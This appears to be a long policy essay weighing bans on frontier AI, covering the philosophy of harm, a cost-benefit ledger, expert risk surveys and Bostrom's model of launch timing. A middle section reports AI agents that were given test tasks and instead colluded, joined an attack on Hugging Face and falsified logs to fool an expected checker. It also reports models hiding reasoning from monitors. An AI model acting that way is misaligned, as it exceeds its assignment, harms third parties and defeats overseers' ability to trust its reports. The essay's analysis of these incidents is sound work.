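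A company might publish a model that a criminal uses to shut down a hospital's computers, and ten patients die. Without that model, the criminal would have used an equally capable one that a rival was about to publish, and attacked the same hospital at the same moment. If we count harm simply by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the first release, the first company harmed nobody, because the patients would have died anyway.

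Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with a *causal model*, a set of equations that describes which events depend on which. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead, and then remove the heart attack. Batman now survives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues consider a thief who robs someone moments before a second thief would have. They ignore the first robbery's effect on the second thief and reach a similar result. Under both methods, the first company's release counts as a cause of the deaths in the hospital example.

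This agrees with how most people assign blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Few people would consider Franz any less guilty because of this.

But a lawmaker also wants to know how many people a law would save. A law that stopped the first company but not its rival would save none of the ten patients. So a campaigner who answers "someone else would have built it" with "that is no excuse" is right about the company's guilt, but has not yet shown that a ban would help anyone.

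AI companies often make a stronger claim, that a rival would do something worse. Richens and colleagues compare two cases of this kind. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent a more skilled thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob from a distance to spare him from being tortured to death. The causal structure is identical, yet people tend to think that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues attribute this to the shooter's intention to prevent the worse outcome. A company that races for profit and happens to keep out a careless competitor is more like the thief.

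Beckers and colleagues point to another weakness in this kind of excuse. In their example, a driverless car finds a stationary car in its path and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger. The manufacturer had given the car only two options, to hit the fence or to hit the other car, and the fence was better. The passenger replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Whether the car made him worse off than he needed to be depends on whether alerting him should count as one of its options. An AI company that must either build a dangerous model or watch a rival build it has a similar pair of options, but a legislature has a third if it can stop both companies.

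### The patient who dies waiting for a cure

On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him, which seems absurd. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) calls such examples one of the most serious challenges to the account.

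Beckers and colleagues reply that whether Robin is harmed depends on what he could expect. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, not getting them would harm him. They think an American waiter who gets no tip is harmed, while a waiter in a country where nobody tips is not. Richens and colleagues add the case of a shop assistant who refuses to hand over clubs that the customer has already paid for.

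Suppose a ban delays a cure for a cancer by two years, and a patient dies in the meantime. She would have lived without the ban, so on the counterfactual account the ban harmed her. On the account of Beckers and colleagues, whether it harmed her depends on the default. She has a strong claim if the law interrupted a treatment she had already begun, but her claim is closer to Robin's if nobody had yet trained the model that would have found the cure.

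In 2026, two commenters on an internet forum disagreed about whether a government harms patients when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. They were discussing Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which estimates what people now alive would lose from delay. One argued that the government does harm patients, just as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop a life-saving operation. The other agreed that the gunman would harm the patient, but not because he used force, since a surgeon who chose to walk out halfway through an operation would harm the patient too. This commenter argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people whom the scientist's later discoveries would have helped. Those people could not sue, whereas someone could sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer.

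The first commenter replied that what mattered was the death, not who could be taken to court. The second conceded that a person who dies is harmed, but held the disease responsible rather than the regulator. On this view, calling the regulation harmful unfairly raises the standard it has to meet, because people expect a stronger justification for doing harm than for failing to prevent it.

The point about lawsuits seems weak, since courts often refuse to hear claims against a legislature for passing a law, even when the law clearly made people worse off. The point about the standard is more serious. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Warren Quinn defended this view by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. He argued that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong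 to the community. Others don't threaten that authority when they merely decline to help you. People who accept this distinction, and who see delaying a cure as allowing deaths rather than causing them, will give less weight to the cures that a ban delays.

A ban may do more than let the patient die, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's view that letting someone die is more acceptable than killing them, partly because the victim loses only the life that the agent's help would have given them. A government that bans the research cannot use this defence, because the company would have provided the help. The government is more like someone who stops a swimmer from rescuing a drowning child than someone who refuses to swim out.

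A ban could still be justified even if some people die because of it. A police officer may stop an ambulance that is about to drive through a crowd, even if the patient inside dies as a result. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about whether the next frontier model poses a similar danger.

Some philosophers reject the distinction altogether. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath, while Jones finds him already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kamm disagrees even about this pair, arguing that if killing one of the men could bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

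Seana Shiffrin's account of harm, discussed in *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015), does not depend on what would otherwise have happened. It holds that people are harmed when their condition conflicts with their will, as is typical of severe pain, disability and early death. For Shiffrin, relieving such conditions matters more than providing benefits of a comparable size to people who are already doing well. On this view, a lawmaker should separate the forgone benefits of a ban that would have relieved harmful conditions, such as a cancer drug that is delayed, from those that would not have, such as cheaper films.

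Bradley drew a more radical conclusion from these puzzles. He called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. A lawmaker can largely follow this advice by asking how well people would fare under each available policy. Alastair Norcross holds a related view, that no act harms anyone outright and we can say only that it leads to a better or worse world than some particular alternative. Eggleston (2025) disputes this in *Some Acts Really Harm*, but a legislature can work with Norcross's view because it has to choose among alternatives anyway. In such a comparison, the patient's death counts against the ban even if the disease caused it and nobody violated her rights.

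The comparison must use the same baseline for benefits and harms. A supporter of a ban can't compare it with a future full of powerful AI when counting the dangers it prevents, then with today's medicine when counting the cures lost. Measured against today's world, a ban that keeps things as they are neither takes anything from anyone nor makes anyone safer. A supporter may still argue that making people worse off than they are now is worse than failing to make them better off, but that is a moral claim about how much each loss should weigh, and it needs its own defence.

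### People who would not otherwise exist

A ban could also affect which people come into existence. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit (1983) imagines a lazy technician who does not check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands. The victims would have existed whatever the technician did, so the choice made them worse off.

In a second case, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise living standards for two hundred years, and this too ends in catastrophe. By then, the policy has changed people's jobs, homes and marriages, and therefore when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. Parfit notes that even the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, must have changed the timing of thousands of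 conceptions. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. The *non-identity problem* is that the victims therefore cannot say the policy made them worse off, provided their lives are worth living overall.

A twenty-year ban on frontier AI would alter the economy enough to change which people are later born, and so would the decision not to have one. If the ban left the world of 2250 poorer, the people living then could not complain that it had harmed them, because without it they would not exist. The same is true if unrestricted AI gradually left people in 2250 with less freedom. On the counterfactual account, then, harms that develop slowly over centuries may have no victims, whether they come from a ban or from unrestricted AI. An AI disaster next year, by contrast, could harm the eight billion people who already exist.

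Parfit thought an act could be wrong even if it made no particular person worse off. He compared two medical programmes, each of which would lead to 1,000 more children a year being born without a certain handicap. In the first, doctors treat pregnant women, so each child is better off than that child would have been without treatment. In the second, doctors advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthier children are born. Parfit was inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile, although only cancelling the first would make particular children worse off.

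People who agree with Parfit here accept some form of the *impersonal view*, which also counts the value of lives whose existence depends on the choice. The *person-affecting view* counts only people who exist or will exist regardless. The two views differ most on human extinction, where the impersonal view adds the loss of all the generations that would have followed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that an impersonal view that simply adds up well-being can imply that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are very good, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

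The choice of view makes little difference when counting effects over the next ten or twenty years, because most of the people affected are already alive. For longer periods, a lawmaker needs to say which view the figures are based on.

### A ledger for bans

With these points settled, the sum itself is short:

net gain = (expected harm × share that does not reappear elsewhere) − forgone benefits − enforcement costs − added danger

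The expected harm is the harm the forbidden models would probably cause under the baseline. The share that does not reappear elsewhere accounts for preemption by excluding harm that another developer would cause anyway. Forgone benefits are those people lose because of the ban, excluding any they still get from elsewhere. Enforcement costs include prison terms and ruined companies as well as inspectors' wages. Added danger covers new risks that the ban creates. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar effect after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying, causing a significant net increase in deaths.

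Suppose a hypothetical model would do 100 units of harm and 40 units of good a year, both spread evenly over the year. If one country bans it, a developer elsewhere produces an equivalent model three months later, so the ban prevents only 25 units of harm and 10 units of good that year. A worldwide ban that held for the whole year would prevent all the harm and all the good, but would cost more to enforce.

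| | National ban | Worldwide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 25 | 100 |
| Forgone benefits | −10 | −40 |
| Enforcement costs | −20 | −50 |
| Net result | −5 | +10 |

The national ban is a mistake even though the model does far more harm than good. The harm the ban prevents would equal the harm it does if the foreign copy took four months to appear instead of three. The worldwide ban would do more harm than it prevents if somebody evaded it in less than ten months. So two people who agree about how dangerous the model is can disagree about the ban because they expect different delays.

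The national ban would do worse if the foreign developer were less careful. If the developer's model did harm at a rate of 120 units a year, it would do 90 units in the remaining nine months instead of 75, and the ban would result in a net harm of 20 units instead of 5.

The result also depends on moral weights. If forgone benefits count for only half as much, the national ban breaks even and the worldwide ban gains 30. But someone who discounts those benefits because the state merely allows their loss should probably give extra weight to what the state itself does to people, such as putting them in prison. If the enforcement costs were mainly harms of that kind and counted double, both bans would lose 20.

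Adding up units of harm assumes that losses of the same size matter equally, whoever bears them, and the total does not show how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to some identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. A ban that delayed medicines might incur this penalty, because the loss would fall mainly on people already seriously ill, whereas a large enough AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

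The harms and benefits of a training ban should be counted separately from those of a release ban. A release ban still lets companies sell access to their models, so most patients could still benefit from a drug that a model helped to discover. The ban mainly hurts people who need the weights themselves. The harm that a release ban prevents is also smaller than the total harm that people might do with the published model, because it includes only the *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds to what they can already do with existing tools.

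## The case for banning the most advanced AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the institute's draft treaty, think a much weaker claim is enough to justify a ban, because no government should accept even a 10 percent chance of extinction. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. He expects that even a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted would concentrate power in a few companies, replace much human work and raise the risk of war between major powers.

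These writers, the backers of the 2025 statement and the sponsors of the American bill disagree about details, but most of their reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers do not know how to control a superintelligence reliably.
2. If they lost control of one, the loss could be total and permanent.
3. Nobody can be sure of detecting the danger before training is complete.
4. Competition prevents companies from stopping on their own.
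5. The law therefore has to stop them, and has to act before anyone can prove that a particular system is dangerous.

The first premise follows from how developers make models, since nobody writes a goal into a model during training. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. *Alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, has not solved this problem. A researcher quoted in Fortune in September 2026 said developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

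Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other dangers they list, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and mass surveillance. A superintelligence that escaped control might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival. Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from accidents, which would be impossible if this one killed everyone.

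The third premise justifies banning training as well as release. Developers cannot predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and once it has one, the state has to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the training run, which takes thousands of specialised chips, because controls on running models would be more invasive.

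### Where a 10 percent risk is enough

The probabilities in the first two premises multiply. If there is a 50 percent chance that developers lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies if they do, the risk of extinction is 10 percent. So neither premise has to be close to certain. Scher and colleagues point out that in the nuclear industry, for example, governments already demand strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

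The third premise can hold even if tests are quite good. Suppose one in ten superintelligent systems would be fatal, and a test during training catches nine out of ten of those. A system that passed would still have about a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The premise can also hold even if each company would probably resist the pressure to compete. If five companies each had an 80 percent chance of holding back, and each decided independently, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five held back.

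Other parts of the case hold only if extinction is nearly as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, people would also have a 90 percent chance of surviving to enjoy whatever a superintelligence could provide, and someone dying of cancer might want to take that gamble. A supporter of the ban can refuse to weigh those benefits only if extinction is almost certain, because then nobody would live to receive them.

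Whether a country has a reason to race its rivals also depends on the level of risk. If a government expects its rival to build a superintelligence with a 20 percent risk of causing extinction, and thinks it could build one itself with a 10 percent risk, it has a reason to get there first. If either system would almost certainly kill everyone, the government gains nothing by winning the race.

Justifying a permanent ban requires near-certainty that no future method will make superintelligence safe enough to build, whereas justifying a pause requires only that today's methods are inadequate. Aguirre comes close to claiming that no such method is possible when he calls superintelligent systems "inherently uncontrollable".

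### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. The best-known evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and some very high ones pulled the mean well above the median.

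AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by noting that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. Three had a median of 5 percent and one had a median of 10 percent, so 10 percent is the high end of a typical researcher's estimate. It is still a plausible figure to argue from, since even 5 percent is far more than any safety regulator would accept for an airliner.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts society from present harms such as discrimination. This objection concerns what people focus on, and the probability of human extinction could be 5 percent even if the critics are right. A more serious weakness of the survey is that nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey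 also predates most of the progress that led to the current bills.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is more recent. It questions AI experts repeatedly, along with "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In its first three surveys, respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts:

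| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 10 percent in the last row differs from the figure that Scher and colleagues use, though the two are easy to confuse. A catastrophe that killed a billion people would count here, so the implied chance of extinction is lower, perhaps much lower. But the question leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control.

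A ban tries to keep the world closer to the slow scenario, so the gap between the columns is more useful for judging it. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people. For someone who accepts both figures for 2100, the extra eight percentage points come to at least 64 million expected deaths, if the catastrophes are equally severe. But the institute asked about rates of progress, not laws, so on these figures a ban would save that many lives only if it worked perfectly and caused no deaths itself.

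After the summer's security incidents, the news outlet Cybernews ran a third survey, questioning 103 AI researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced work. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping such work. Yet almost half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and "major risk" can mean many things, but the survey shows that a researcher can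 want to slow AI development without expecting extinction.

Some higher figures deserve less weight. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 percent before the speakers began, probably because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 AI models to the 2023 question. Those models were trained on human writing, including that of people who cite 10 percent, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

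### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Errors in the test made an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software.

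In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, and joined because they thought it would help their peers. Some risked their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

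The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records that METR examined contained small falsifications, all apparently trials of the technique. The agents were trying to deceive an automated checker that they believed would read the records, but OpenAI had never built one.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had about 1,300 records, many far too long to read, so they gave most of the analysis to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Around 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

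Many engineers would call this an ordinary security failure. The agents were trying to get a better test score, which is very different from trying to overthrow humanity. OpenAI had told them to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and let them share a system that nobody had designed to keep users apart. It had also switched off the filters that would probably have blocked much of the attack. Somebody had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they took instructions from one another. A company can fix all of these problems without a criminal law.

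Supporters of a ban reply that the security lapses explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they had recognised as wrong. They also think the modest motive helps their case, because their argument requires only that a system pursue a goal without enough regard for people, not that it be malicious. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

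The reply is persuasive about the first premise. A company that cannot keep its current agents to their assignments has no good reason to be confident about much stronger ones. The attack is much weaker evidence for the second premise. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. They spent days trying to fool a checker that did not exist, so they were not superintelligent, and nobody can infer from their behaviour how a superintelligence would act.

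If these are ordinary security failures, they should become rarer as companies fix their systems, but supporters of a ban expect them to become more serious as the agents improve. A ban on releasing advanced models, without a ban on training them, would not have prevented the attack, because most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to publish.

### Doubts inside the companies

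*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

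The more than two dozen sources know more about the models than any outsider, but they are a small part of two large companies, and people who fear a product are more likely to speak to a reporter. Mills also notes that the internal models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field. The report is therefore about frontier models that are hard to control, and its relevance to superintelligence depends on whether models get harder to control as they become more capable.

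Some employees have spoken under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". None of these statements came with test results that outsiders could check. After Mills's report, Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Testimony under oath would be better evidence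 than anonymous interviews.

Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company was describing its own responsibilities, but the statement is also one of the best arguments for regulating training and internal use as well as release.

### Whether companies would stop by themselves

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. The sponsors present their bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

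A dispute over military contracts shows the competitive pressure on AI companies. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic refused terms the department wanted, and how OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him.

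But companies do sometimes hold back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. So the fourth premise is false if it means that no company ever slows down, but a weaker version still holds, that no company will stop for years while its rivals carry on. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after news of the slowdown, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, has praised a proposal for limits on the whole industry. A law that applied to every company could change the decision of an executive who would stop if everyone else had to.

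### What would stay legal, and for how long

Few supporters of a ban want to give up AI altogether. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced the 2025 statement, says that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems. Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that excels at designing proteins but does nothing else would be legal, as would a general assistant that needs a person to direct it. Aguirre believes such tools could transform medicine and science. If so, a ban would give up much less than its opponents fear, but nobody yet knows how many of AI's benefits depend on the banned combination.

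Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but would strictly limit new training. They would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations as the proposal would allow.

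Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because a limit on computing power alone would not last. They estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After five years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level anyone would monitor. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no other way to make the halt work.

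Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They accept the risk of government abuse because they think the alternative is worse, since without the treaty between one and ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence.

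The treaty might last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of successful alignment research, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under international monitoring. The conditions in the 2025 statement are scientific consensus and public support. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures for the statement, and that the institute's own polling found 64 percent agreement and 5 percent support for the status quo. Aguirre would also leave the decision to humanity as a whole.

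Some AI researchers think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that those systems would already have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable enough to do useful work against their own inclinations, and that nobody can yet be confident of either. But their own plan has a similar difficulty, because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which the treaty would forbid. Researchers could succeed repeatedly with weaker models and still not know whether their methods would work on a superintelligence, so the scientific consensus that is supposed to end the ban might never form.

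## The case that a ban would cost more lives than it saves

A ban that waited for scientific consensus might last for decades, and many of the people alive when it began would die before it ended. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and the effects of old age. If a superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, about 62 million more people would die for each year of delay.

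The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in his February 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence. It is unexpected from him because he has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which writers who oppose superintelligence often use, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something else. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he notes that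 one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, roughly as many as now occur in 15 months. So even if a superintelligence would end all death on its first day, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Whether a ban saves more lives than it loses therefore depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay.

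### The 97 percent rule

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, so he counts only the interests of people who already exist. His first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, and if it stayed constant, a person could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

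Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If better medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The general form also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here *m₀* is the share of people who die each year without superintelligence, and *m₁* is the share after a successful launch. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so the first example has m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The weights *q₀* and *q₁* measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life became twice as good, the limits would rise to 98.6 percent in the first example and 67 percent in the second.

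The rule identifies which choice gives people more expected years, but that choice may still be unacceptable. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody. Hardly anyone would permit the first. A defender might reply that deliberately killing people is worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, but the gamble could also prevent any later generations from existing, while the 3 percent who survived the first launch could still have descendants.

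### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model assumes that waiting makes a launch safer, much as a patient may postpone an operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. The risk of a fatal launch starts at *p₀* and falls by a constant proportion *r* each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at the rate *m₀*.

As an illustration, let the risk start at 50 percent and shrink by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. Once the risk has fallen to *p*, another year of waiting removes about 0.1 × p of it. During that year, 2.5 percent of people die, and each of them loses the 1 − p chance that a launch would have saved them. The gain and the loss are equal when 0.1 × p = 0.025 × (1 − p), which gives a risk of 20 percent. The exact answer is slightly lower because the survivors also get another year of ordinary life while they wait:

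p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 19.4%

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*) = 10 × ln(50/19.4) ≈ 9.5 years

Waiting is therefore worthwhile for about nine and a half years, until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. People alive today could then expect about 900 more years on average, compared with 700 with an immediate launch and 40 with no launch. Bostrom's table gives a wait of 9.4 years because he treats the 10 percent as the reduction over a whole year.

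The best wait before launch is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the starting risk were 50 percent and research halved it each year, people should wait 3.9 years. If research cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately. The wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real.

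These results count against the claim that a 10 percent risk of extinction is enough to justify a ban. By Bostrom's formula, a delay when the risk is 10 percent benefits people now alive only if research cuts that risk by at least about a fifth each year.

But the model's death rate is far too high for a short wait. If one person in 40 died each year, a population of eight billion would lose 200 million people a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people who have decades left do not die in the next few years. At today's death rate of about 0.78 percent, the best wait in the worked example is about 20 years, when the risk has fallen to 6.5 percent. This is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is probably between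 nine and a half and 20 years. Delay would also be easier to justify if the risk started at 10 percent, since at today's death rate research would have to cut it by only about 6 percent a year.

### The same calculation for humanity as a whole

Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work, but the same reasoning applies to it with a different death rate. If humanity's survival matters most, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would remove it, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent. Falling that far from 50 percent takes 10 × ln(50/0.99), or about 39 years.

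| What people lose by waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Lives, at today's death rate | 0.78% | 6.5% | 20 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The table's figures are illustrative and assume that the AI risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by 10 percent a year. Most of the disagreement between the two views comes from the yearly background risk, which is much higher for an individual's death than it probably is for human extinction. Nobody knows the background risk of extinction, but if it were 1 percent a year, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival should launch after about 17 years, at an AI risk of 9 percent.

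Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied this kind of trade-off and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. Binder also pointed out that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Better safety methods might then persuade such people to launch sooner, so these methods would not always make humanity safer.

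Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays to new technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. The paper became one of the main sources for the view that the long-term future should dominate such decisions. The forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that conclusion. According to the essay, people who want a different framework for AI than the one they use for housing, medicine or war rely on the claim that risks to human existence have extraordinary moral weight. Someone who rejects that claim will find the first two rows of the table more relevant than the third.

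### Discounting and caution

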